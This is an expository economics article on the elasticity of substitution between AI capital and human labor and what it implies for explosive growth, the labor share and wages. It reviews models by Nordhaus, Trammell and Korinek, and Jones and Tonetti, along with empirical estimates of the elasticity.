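# The Elasticity of Substitution Between AI and Labor in Debates About Economic Growth

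## What the elasticity measures, and how a value above 1 could make growth explode

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input to production can replace another. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and economic growth, the two inputs are capital and human labor. If σ is below 1, a shortage of workers will hold back output even as an economy accumulates more and better machines. If σ is above 1, this constraint can disappear. Machines may then sustain growth on their own, at a rate that keeps rising, while workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero.

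### Capital, labor and their shares of income

Labor means human work. Capital means the other things people use to produce, such as factories, tools, vehicles and computers. In the simplest models, all income goes either to people for their work or to the owners of capital, and these fractions are called the labor share and the capital share. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a 2026 interview with two economists, Patel puts the labor share at about 60% and the capital share at 30 to 40%.

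Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of renting machines, and employers shift toward machines in response. If the ratio of machines to workers rises by 5%, σ is roughly 0.5, and if it rises by 20%, σ is roughly 2. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when σ is above 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, illustrates gross complements with hammers and hands. Extra hammers quickly lose value when there are too few hands to swing them, and plentiful hammers make hands more valuable.

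These models count AI as capital, even when it does work that a person used to do, because companies can use savings to build and own ever more chips, data centers and robots, which they cannot do with workers. Better AI can make each unit of capital more productive, and it can also make capital a closer substitute for labor, which raises σ. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek reserve the word "transformative" for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth by itself. They also show that substitution can become easier without any sudden invention. If a robot that can do all human work exists but has a high fixed cost, nobody builds it while wages are low. Ordinary growth raises wages until building the robot is profitable, and from then on capital and labor are perfect substitutes at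 the margin.

Most of the argument runs on one formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. The weight a, between 0 and 1, governs the importance of capital. A and B are levels of technology. A rise in A is capital-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect as more machines, and a rise in B is labor-augmenting, meaning it has the same effect as more workers. The substitution parameter ρ is another way to express σ. It is negative for gross complements and positive for gross substitutes. For perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, ρ is 1, and output is the sum of what machines and workers produce. When σ is 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in which the income shares never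 change.

### Why the dividing line is 1

As capital per worker grows, machines become less scarce, so each machine earns less relative to a worker. If capital per worker rises by 1%, these relative earnings fall by 1/σ percent. When σ is 1, the fall in relative earnings offsets the rise in capital, and the capital share of income stays the same. When σ is below 1, the fall is larger than the rise and the capital share shrinks, and when σ is above 1, the fall is smaller and the capital share grows. More exactly, if capital per worker rises by a factor of x, the ratio of capital income to labor income changes by a factor of x^ρ.

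The table applies the CES formula to an economy in which capital initially earns one third of income. Capital per worker then rises tenfold while technology stays the same.

| σ | Capital share afterwards | Output multiplied by | Wages multiplied by | Return on a unit of capital multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | 44% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
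| 2 | 61% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.54 |
| Infinite | 83% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The higher σ is, the more output rises. This is a general property of the formula, so *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow* (de La Grandville, 2007) compares a higher σ to technical progress. Wages do not follow the same pattern, but they need not fall when the labor share does. At σ = 2, the labor share drops from 67% to 39%, but wages rise to 1.7 times their original level. Even with perfect substitution, wages stay where they began.

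In the table, a tenfold increase in capital raises output at most fourfold, which is not explosive growth. Growth can explode only if the extra output is turned into more capital and the machines keep improving.

### How the growth rate comes to rise

The model that most of this debate refers back to comes from Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of the article that appeared in a journal as Nordhaus (2021). William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, considers only "information capital", such as computers and software, and places every other input under labor. Labor grows at a constant rate n. Capital-augmenting technology grows at a constant rate h, and there is no labor-augmenting progress. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital. Output growth is then a weighted average:

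growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × n

Here α is the capital share. Saving adds sY to the capital stock K each year, so capital grows at a rate of sY/K before depreciation.

If σ is below 1, the capital share α falls toward zero as effective capital (AK) outgrows labor. Output growth then falls toward n, the growth rate of labor, so output per person stops rising even though machines keep improving at the same rate. If σ equals 1, α is constant and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With machines improving by 10% a year (h) and a capital share of one third, output grows 5 percentage points a year faster than labor.

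If σ is above 1, α rises toward 1, because effective capital outgrows labor and substitution is easy enough for capital to collect an ever larger part of income. Labor's contribution becomes negligible, and output becomes proportional to effective capital: Y = cAK, for some constant c. Now divide both sides by K. Output per unit of capital is cA, so it rises at the rate h. But capital grows at s times output per unit of capital, so the growth rate of capital must rise as well, and it pulls the growth rate of output up with it:

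growth of output = h + sY/K, where Y/K itself grows at the rate h

With h at 10% a year, the second term doubles about every seven years, and nothing in the model stops it.

Steady technical progress therefore produces accelerating growth, so Nordhaus does not need to assume that AI speeds up research. But the progress is essential, because with A fixed, Y/K would level off and the economy would grow at a constant rate, which is exponential but not explosive. Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction for perfect substitutes, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The stock of machines grows exponentially if that number is constant, but if it rises, the stock might double in the first year and triple in the second.

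Explosive growth depends just as much on capital itself being a product. Nordhaus compares his result with a case in which consumers, rather than producers, switch easily toward information goods. Spending then moves to the fast-improving sector, and overall growth approaches that sector's rate, say 10% a year, and stays there. The explosive case requires machines that make machines with hardly any human help, and no industry has reached that point. Trammell told Patel that capital earns only about half of the value of American computers and electronics, counting every supplier down the chain.

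Nordhaus found the result surprising enough to check with a simulation. He held labor constant, set σ at 1.25 and let capital-augmenting technology improve by 10% a year. Output growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, around the time the capital share passes 80%. It passes 200% a year after about 70 years. The labor share approaches zero, yet wages grow faster and faster, by 200% a year in year 80, because output grows much faster than labor's share of it shrinks. If capital grows more slowly, the same thing happens much later, provided that effective capital still outgrows labor. The 10% rate is an assumption, and Nordhaus concluded from his tests on American data that no singularity was near.

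The wage result is less secure than the rest, since it holds when capital has only one use. Trammell and Korinek give an example with two sectors, one that robots run alone and one in which people work with equipment. When robots improve, owners move capital out of equipment and into robots, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment earns one third of income in the human sector, wages rise only when labor-augmenting technology improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

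### Saving and depreciation

The formulas above leave out depreciation, the loss of capital each year as machines wear out, although Nordhaus's model does subtract it from saving. With depreciation, a σ above 1 is not enough for endless growth at a given level of technology. The economy must replace worn-out machines before it can add to its stock, and whether it can do both depends on how much machines can produce without additional workers.

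Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, had already found a condition of this kind. One of his examples is a production function whose elasticity, as de La Grandville points out, is 2. Solow measured output net of depreciation, so in his condition saving only has to keep up with the growth of the labor force, since new workers need capital. If the saving rate was high enough relative to that growth, capital and output per worker rose forever. If it was lower, output per worker settled at a steady level, and workers kept a positive share of income.

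For the general case, take a constant labor force. As capital accumulates, each machine has fewer workers to combine with, and output per unit of capital falls. With σ at or below 1 it falls toward zero. With σ above 1 it falls only to a floor:

A(Y₀/K₀)π^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₀/K₀ is initial output per unit of capital, π is the initial capital share, and A equals 1 at the start. With technology fixed, capital can keep accumulating indefinitely only if the saving rate times this floor exceeds the depreciation rate. De La Grandville gives a limiting growth rate of the same form.

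An example economy has three dollars of capital for each dollar of annual output, so a dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year. The capital share is one third, people save 25% of output, and 5% of capital depreciates each year. The floor then has to exceed 20 cents, because saving a quarter of 20 cents provides only the 5 cents needed to replace depreciated capital.

| σ | Floor with the starting technology | Rise in A needed to reach 20 cents | Years at 10% a year |
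|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 11 cents | 1.8-fold | 6 |
| 2 | 3.7 cents | 5.4-fold | 18 |
| 1.25 | 0.14 cents | 146-fold | 52 |

With the starting technology, even perfect substitutes fail the test. How far σ exceeds 1 also matters a great deal. At 1.25, machines without additional workers are so unproductive at first that they need half a century of rapid improvement to pass the test, which helps explain why Nordhaus's simulation, which uses the same σ, takes about 70 years to leave the chart. Output grows in the meantime because A is rising, but only from year 52 could capital keep growing even if A stopped rising.

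A constant saving rate is a simplification, since people might save less as they become richer. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, this cannot prevent the acceleration. The return on capital rises with A, which gives people a reason to postpone more of their consumption. The result fails only if people's willingness to shift consumption between years falls fast enough as they become richer.

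### Whether the labor share must reach zero

Trammell and Patel apply this theory to the economist Thomas Piketty's claim in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital and labor were gross complements and accumulation by the rich lowered the capital share. They expect him to be right under full automation, which they define as a state where capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. The capital share would then rise to 1, and each technological advance could permanently raise the growth rate.

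Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, grants that easy substitution would raise the capital share but disputes the inference that the share would reach 100%. For labor's share to reach zero, he argues, either capital and labor must be perfect substitutes or capital must accumulate without bound. Unbounded accumulation requires the return on capital to stay above depreciation plus the 3 to 5% a year that savers want in exchange for waiting. If the return falls to that level, accumulation stops, perhaps with the capital share at 60% or 80%.

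Even under perfect substitution, labor's share of income goes to zero only if effective capital keeps growing. In the formula Y = AK + BL, a worker still produces B however much capital there is, and in the first table labor keeps 17% of income after capital has grown tenfold. This contradicts Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labor worthless regardless of the amount of capital. The dispute is therefore about capital accumulation and technology.

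Solow's example supports Albrecht here, at least for any fixed level of technology. With σ = 2, the rates of saving and depreciation used above, and A at its starting level, the labor share settles at 57%. Tripling A would lower it to 25%, and raising A to five times its starting level would lower it to 4%. The labor share approaches zero only if A exceeds 5.4 times its starting level. It is less clear how much the difference between 4% and zero matters. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, notes that a labor share stuck below 5% would have much the same implications for inheritance and the concentration of influence as a share of zero.

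Albrecht also argues that the progress that makes machines good substitutes for people makes last year's machines obsolete, and so worth less. An AI chip might lose 5% of its value a year to physical decay and another 20 to 30% because better chips arrive. With depreciation at 30% and impatience at 3%, capital would have to earn more than 33% a year, however much of it already existed. Trammell and Patel expect faster obsolescence too. They cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips on which much AI runs, depreciate by 30% a year, compared with an older rule of thumb of 5 to 10% for capital in general.

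Albrecht's condition compares the hurdle with a fixed limiting productivity of capital, but if A keeps rising, that limit rises in proportion and eventually passes any fixed hurdle. In the limit capital earns all income, so the floors in the second table (11%, 3.7% and 0.14%) are also rates of return. Lifting them to 33% requires A to rise about 3-fold for perfect substitutes, 9-fold for σ = 2 and 241-fold for σ = 1.25, which takes roughly 11, 23 and 58 years if A grows 10% a year. Albrecht also requires capital to clear the hurdle forever, but this doesn't make the condition any stricter in the CES model, because the return never drops below its floor.

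A 10% rate of progress is too slow to be consistent with such a high hurdle. If better models take 25% off the value of existing machines each year, new machines must be improving by about a third each year for the same money. At that pace, the same thresholds are reached after about 4, 8 and 19 years. Obsolescence could hold back accumulation permanently only if its rate kept rising with A, which would require ever faster progress.

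These figures are rough, and the high depreciation and fast progress of AI chips are not typical of the whole capital stock, much of which consists of buildings that lose value and improve slowly. The reply also holds only if A keeps rising. If machines improved threefold and then stopped improving, an economy with σ = 2 would end up in Albrecht's intermediate scenario, with labor still earning a quarter of income. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell allows that new goods might slow or even block the acceleration, though he thinks it unlikely that they would do so for good. Albrecht adds that returns could also fall if the machines need land, which the two-input formula cannot represent.

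## What the argument assumes about tasks, land and demand for human work

The two-input formula leaves out land and treats all work as a single input and all goods as a single product. The prediction of explosive growth and a vanishing labor share depends more on some of these simplifications than on others.

### Automating production and automating research

In their survey, Trammell and Korinek ask when AI would end the roughly constant growth of the industrial era, and what would then happen to wages and the labor share. They distinguish automating production, where machines build more machines, from automating research, where machines design better ones. They find that automating production is enough to accelerate growth greatly under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone may not be enough, because production would still need people and new ideas become harder to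 find.

In Trammell and Korinek's main model of research, technology grows at a rate proportional to R^λ/A^β, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, λ measures how much additional researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If machines take over research while production still needs people, better technology raises output, which funds more research machines, but it also makes the next advance harder. With a constant population, growth then explodes only if λ is greater than β. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third for λ/β. At that value, progress would still depend on population growth, and automating research would raise technology's long-run growth rate only from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

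The ratio may be much higher in the industries that matter most for AI. It is about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that industry has not benefited from advances elsewhere, and above 1 for AI software. But extra researchers hardly help if experiments have to run one after another, and companies may invest less in innovations that competitors will soon replace.

The table simplifies Trammell and Korinek's summary of long-run outcomes. "Accelerating" means the growth rate keeps rising, and "hyperbolic" means it rises so fast that output would become infinite at a finite date. For research, they give only the effect on growth, and they assume that the population grows.

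| Machines can do | Further assumption | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Gross but imperfect substitutes for labor | Accelerating | Falls to zero | Accelerating |
| Production | Perfect substitutes | Accelerating | Falls to zero | Stagnant |
| Production of machines | σ = 1 in consumer goods | Accelerating | Ambiguous | Accelerating |
| Production | Imperfect substitutes; land required | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Ambiguous |
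| Production | Perfect substitutes; land required | Faster but steady | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Research | λ below β | Faster but steady | – | – |
| Research | λ equal to β | Accelerating | – | – |
| Research | λ above β | Hyperbolic | – | – |
| Research | Experiments must run in sequence | Faster but steady | – | – |
| Research | Rapid replacement deters investment | Ambiguous | – | – |
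| Both | Land required; very weak feedback from research | Steady or accelerating | – | – |
| Both | All other cases | Hyperbolic | – | – |

### When some tasks still need people

The production rows all assume that machines become gross substitutes for labor. Whether this happens depends on how many tasks machines can perform and on the task elasticity, which measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

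Trammell and Korinek set out a model with many equally important tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do a share b. The task elasticity is below 1, so every task is essential. If capital is plentiful, machines do everything they can and workers concentrate on the rest. Each automated task then gets K/b units of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) units of labor, and output is

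Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ now comes from the task elasticity and is negative. With unlimited capital the first term disappears, and labor alone determines output. At a task elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed L/(1 − b)²:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Maximum output, as a multiple of the labor supply |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit |

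Each time the number of tasks left to workers halves, they can put twice as much labor into each one. Partial automation therefore has the same effect as labor-augmenting technology. Automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year is equivalent to a 2% annual rise in workers' productivity, about what rich countries have had since the Industrial Revolution. Automation can therefore continue for centuries without causing explosive growth.

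As long as b is fixed, σ between capital and labor equals the task elasticity. It is 0.5 whether machines can do half of all tasks or 99% of them, and it becomes infinite only at 100%. A σ below 1 is therefore little guide to how close an economy is to full automation. Growing from the output cap at half to the cap at 99% would take three decades at 30% a year, so an economy could change enormously while people remained essential.

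Trammell and Korinek take another route to perfect substitution from Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). If automation advances faster than capital accumulates, there are too few machines for all the tasks that machines could do. People continue to do some of those tasks, and each new machine replaces a worker. If one machine is defined as whatever does one person's work, this happens when there are fewer than nine machines per worker at b = 90%, or fewer than 99 at b = 99%.

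New tasks could postpone full automation, as they have in the past. But Trammell and Korinek point out that human abilities are finite, and machines with all those abilities could do the new tasks too.

### How long the last tasks will take

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones illustrates the idea with computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

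Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, set the task elasticity at 0.3. To measure automation, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each task was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

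These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgment. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They consider three possibilities:

- Machines never learn to do some tasks. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year.
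- Machines can do everything by some date, and growth explodes.
- The share of human tasks approaches zero without ever reaching it.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend, and the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

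In the third case, even the slow path under the historical calibration eventually reaches growth of 19% a year. That calibration is also close to producing explosive growth, which occurs when Jones and Tonetti's measure of the strength of the feedback between ideas and output exceeds 1. Their value is 0.95, but raising the task elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 in their approximate formula, with everything else unchanged, gives 1.3.

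They also calculate that GDP would rise by only 18% if AI did all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. But this calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, GDP would rise by about 48%, and by more once companies had built more equipment for the additional workers.

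Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model spreads innovation evenly across tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to direct it at the bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by accumulating data. When tasks are gross complements in that model, capital likewise flows toward those with little data, without any central direction, and automation keeps advancing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number could grow with investment. Because capital in the model Coey criticizes already replaces people completely in any task it can do, the effect of this addition depends on whether digital workers could do the remaining tasks.

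In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier and that AI is more general-purpose than Jones and Tonetti allow. Bayesian Investor grants that dementia care or professional sport might resist automation, but industry does not need these tasks to expand. This seems right. Jones and Tonetti, however, assume a single product that serves as consumption, equipment and research input, so in their model a shortage of nurses slows the construction of chip factories. If machine-building has no weak links of its own, capital can multiply quickly even while some services still depend on people. The remaining limits would be physical ones such as energy.

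### Land and other resources in fixed supply

Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land for short, to the production function:

Y = A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1 − ᾱ)

W is the quantity of land and F combines capital and labor. The elasticity between land and everything else is 1, so the land share is always 1 − ᾱ. Under full automation, capital eventually earns the rest. In steady growth capital grows as fast as output, so g = gA + ᾱg, where g is the growth rate of output and gA that of technology. This gives

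g = gA/(1 − ᾱ)

After automation, with a land share of 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as technology. Before automation, with a capital share of one third and a constant population, it grows 1.5 times as fast. If technology improves by 1% a year, automation raises annual growth from 1.5% to 20%. Growth is no longer explosive, although for most purposes the difference would hardly matter. If machines also take over research, technology's growth rate can itself rise, and hyperbolic growth is possible again.

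Trammell and Korinek choose a land share of 5% because natural resources earn a smaller share of income than that today, and their share is not clearly rising. But a low share is weak evidence that land won't limit growth if land and other inputs are gross complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial land share of 5%, a tenfold increase in all other inputs would raise the land share to 34%, and output could never grow more than 20-fold. Only technology that saves land could lift that limit.

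They accept that resources might eventually stop growth, but not soon. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. The elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs also tends to be low over short periods and considerably higher over long ones, as people find ways to use less energy.

### Whether wages rise

If capital and labor are the only inputs, adding capital cannot lower wages. *Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu 2025) gives a short proof. Let f(k) be output per worker when each worker has k units of capital. Each unit of capital earns f′(k), so the wage is what remains, f(k) − kf′(k). Its derivative is −kf″(k), which is never negative as long as each extra unit of capital adds no more output than the one before. The result holds for any elasticity of substitution σ, but it requires constant returns to scale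 and fixed technology.

Technology may not stay fixed. Acemoglu shows that abundant capital can encourage companies to automate more, which can reduce the demand for labor by more than the extra capital raises it. In his growth model, a higher saving rate can lower wages at first, but wages still rise in the long run.

In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where machines take over every task by a certain date, wages first rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek regard the initial rise as robust, because partial automation works like labor-augmenting technology. They are less sure of the final wage level, because economists cannot use past data to distinguish workers' productivity from the weight of their tasks in production, and the wage after full automation depends on that distinction.

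Land makes falling wages more likely. If all technical progress is capital-augmenting, wages rise only if σ is less than 1 divided by the land share (equivalently, if ᾱ exceeds ρ). That threshold is 20 when the land share is 5%, and 5 when it is 20%. If machines and workers are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite and always exceeds the threshold. The return on a machine then settles at a constant level, because land limits what more machines can add. A worker earns as much as the machines that could do the same work, and as machines improve, fewer of them are needed, so the wage falls.

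Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses the same structure with physical capital in place of land. The model combines AI and labor in one CES formula, then combines the result with physical capital, which has a fixed share of 33%. More AI raises wages if σ between AI and labor is below 1/0.33, or about 3, and lowers them if σ is higher. Yango assumes a value of 2 but admits that direct estimates are scarce. The threshold assumes a fixed stock of physical capital. Since companies can build more offices and equipment but not more land, the threshold matters most when AI expands much faster than everything else.

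### Whether people will keep paying for human work

Even if machines could do every task, some people might still want a human teacher or musician. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which this demand preserves the labor share without slowing growth. Machines build more machines without human labor, but consumer goods require both capital and labor, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If a third of spending on consumer goods goes to capital and the capital stock grows 30% a year, consumption grows 10% a year and workers still receive the other two thirds. If machines also improve, growth accelerates.

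They set this case aside because it requires the elasticity to be exactly 1. If it were higher, the labor share would fall to zero. If it were lower, labor would remain scarce and well paid, but consumption growth would depend on improvements in what workers can do. Rapid consumption growth and a high labor share are therefore hard to sustain together.

Trammell shows how little demand for human work the high-share outcome requires. In his example, satisfaction from machine-made goods can reach 10 units and satisfaction from human services only 1:

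u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If L stays at 1 while K grows, the value of one more unit of machine-made goods, which sets their price, eventually falls faster than their quantity rises. Labor's share of spending is 9% at K = 1, 52% at K = 5 and 99% at K = 10.

Trammell expects the labor share to approach zero, partly because natural resources, patented goods and fast transport routes may be scarce as well as labor. Mining already makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Human services also take up customers' time, which they could spend on alternatives that keep improving. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi might not accept a ride with a human driver even for free. People who compete for status may compete over who owns the most capital, which would not raise wages.

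His main reason is that the example holds the range of machine-made goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would get enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed close to zero.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks performers are the wrong comparison. In *What will be scarce?*, he describes a "relational sector" that includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality, where the person is part of what the customer buys. He told Patel that a doctor's job could belong to it even if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. He claims that labor's share may shrink but will remain substantial.

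Part of Imas's evidence comes from an experiment in which people bid on art prints. Telling bidders that a print was the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44% and of AI-generated work by 21%. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. The experiment is evidence that people prefer human work, but it can't predict how much of their income very rich people would spend on it. The household data have a similar weakness, since today's rich can buy only goods that already exist.

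Imas and Trammell both cite a study by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. But the national labor share fell as the country grew richer, because new technology made production more capital-intensive. Imas takes this as evidence of two opposing forces, and Trammell expects the effect of technology to remain stronger. Settling the question would require data on how much more people will pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service, and Imas told Patel that nobody has collected those data.

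## Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Most published estimates of σ between capital and labor are below 1, though several prominent ones are above it. Each estimate depends on an assumption about technology that researchers cannot confirm with the same data, so more data alone would not resolve the disagreement.

### Separating substitution from technology

In the CES formula, the ratio of capital income to labor income is proportional to (AK/BL)^ρ. Statistical agencies measure capital (K), labor (L) and both kinds of income, but nobody observes A and B, the levels of capital-augmenting and labor-augmenting technology. A rise in capital's share may therefore be due to easy substitution or to technology that has shifted demand toward capital.

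Suppose that capital per worker doubles over 30 years and capital income rises by 10% relative to labor income. If technology improved machines and workers at the same rate, σ is 1.16. But the same figures fit a σ of 0.5 equally well if labor-augmenting technology improved 2.7% a year faster than capital-augmenting technology, or a σ of 2 if it improved 1.7% a year faster.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that for any value of the elasticity of substitution, σ, some path of technology reproduces the observed data. To estimate σ, economists therefore need changes in wages or capital costs that are unrelated to technology, or they have to assume how technology evolved.

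Nordhaus took the second route, using official data on American non-farm business. He regressed the ratio of the two income shares on the ratio of capital to labor. One version assumes B/A never changes, and the other adds a time trend, which lets B/A change at a constant rate.

| Period | σ without a trend | σ with a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

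For the full period the standard errors are only 0.02 and 0.09, so chance does not explain the gap. When Nordhaus allows for errors that persist from year to year, the two estimates become 1.12 and 0.75, and neither differs significantly from 1. He concludes that σ is somewhere near 1 and that on this question "the data speak softly if at all."

Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, finds the same pattern in American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. His estimate is 1.9 without a trend and 0.56 with one, but the second has a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.07. A trend absorbs most of the long-run movement in wages and capital costs, so the regression relies mostly on short-lived deviations. Companies take years to replace equipment, so the resulting estimate may be too low for questions about long-run growth.

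*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reports simulations in which researchers could recover both σ and the bias of technology by estimating the production function together with the input demand equations. This method still requires assumptions about the path of technology, and León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that wrong assumptions can bias the estimate of σ substantially.

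### Estimates for capital and labor

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) estimates σ by comparing countries instead of relying on the history of one. Since the early 1980s, investment goods such as computers have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and the labor share has fallen in most countries. If σ is above 1, the labor share should fall furthest in countries where the relative price of investment goods fell most. The paper uses this relationship to estimate σ at about 1.25 and concludes that cheaper investment goods explain roughly half of the fall in the labor share.

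Raval objects that the method works only if changes in capital-augmenting technology were unrelated to changes in the price of capital. Most countries also import nearly all their capital goods, so prices may have fallen furthest where governments opened up to trade, and trade can lower the labor share in other ways. Glover and Short (2019) tracked economies as they moved toward a steady state and estimated σ to be near or below 1. On their estimate, capital accumulation cannot explain the global decline in labor's share.

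Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, started from individual American factories. Wages differ between places for reasons unrelated to factory technology, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. By comparing factories that face different wages, they estimated σ within a plant at 0.3 to 0.5. But higher wages also help capital-intensive plants take customers from labor-intensive ones, which raises substitution in the whole industry. In their simplest model,

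σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × ε

where ε is the elasticity of demand for each plant's product. The index χ measures how much plants differ in capital intensity. It is 0 if all plants use the same mix, and 1 if some use only capital and the others only labor. With σ at 0.4 within plants, ε at 4 and χ at 0.05, for example, σ for the industry is 0.58, and a third of that comes from customers switching between plants. Their full model puts σ for American manufacturing at 0.5 to 0.7.

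Labor's share of manufacturing income fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Oberfield and Raval attribute the fall to technology that shifted demand away from labor. So when σ is below 1, automation can still lower the labor share, even though capital accumulation does not.

In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, the largest survey of the evidence, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. The average drops to 0.3 after they correct for three problems together: publication bias, the use of comparisons between countries, and the omission of the equation for capital demand. In a 2019 version, they attributed at least half of the drop to publication bias, so correcting for that alone would leave an average of about 0.6 or less.

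The correction for comparisons between countries counts against Karabarbounis and Neiman's result, but it is debatable because differences between countries may reveal long-run substitution that doesn't show up in annual data. However, Raval cites a study of American industries that isolated long-run movements in capital costs and still found an elasticity of only 0.40 to 0.65. A value below 1 is better supported for the economy of recent decades.

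### What Piketty's prediction required

Piketty's prediction of rising inequality depended on a σ above 1. In his model, the ratio of capital to annual output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 12% of output and growth slows from 3% to 1%, capital rises from 4 to 12 times annual output. This threefold rise would increase capital's share of income from 30% to 43% if σ is 1.5, but reduce it from 30% to 10% if σ is 0.5.

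Piketty estimated σ at 1.3 to 1.6 because the capital-output ratio and the capital share had moved together, falling from 1910 to 1950 and rising from 1980 to 2010. This inference assumes that capital-augmenting technology stayed constant or moved independently of the capital-output ratio, so it is subject to the problem that Diamond and colleagues identified.

Critics also rejected his measure of capital, which is the market value of wealth. If house prices rise, measured capital rises even if nothing is built. Raval removes capital gains from the data for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and the fall and later rise in the capital-output ratio disappear in all four. In the three European countries, the ratio even grew between 1910 and 1950, while the capital share fell.

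Piketty also measured income after depreciation, while most studies measure it before. Converted to the more common measure, his range rises to between 1.7 and 2.1, compared with a median of 0.54 across the 44 estimates that Raval compiled.

### Estimates for AI

All these figures are for capital as a whole, most of which has little to do with AI. Nordhaus looked at information capital separately by checking whether types of capital that became cheaper also became a larger part of the total capital stock. If they did, the elasticity is above 1. His estimate for information-processing equipment was 1.57 for 1929 to 2015 but only 0.71 for 2000 to 2015. For software, it was 1.25 in the later period.

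Nordhaus's calculation compares information capital only with other capital, although he presents the results as elasticities between information capital and other inputs. Because the calculation leaves out labor, it is evidence about whether companies buy computers instead of other assets. The method also gives erratic results, including a value of 387 for research and development in the 1990s.

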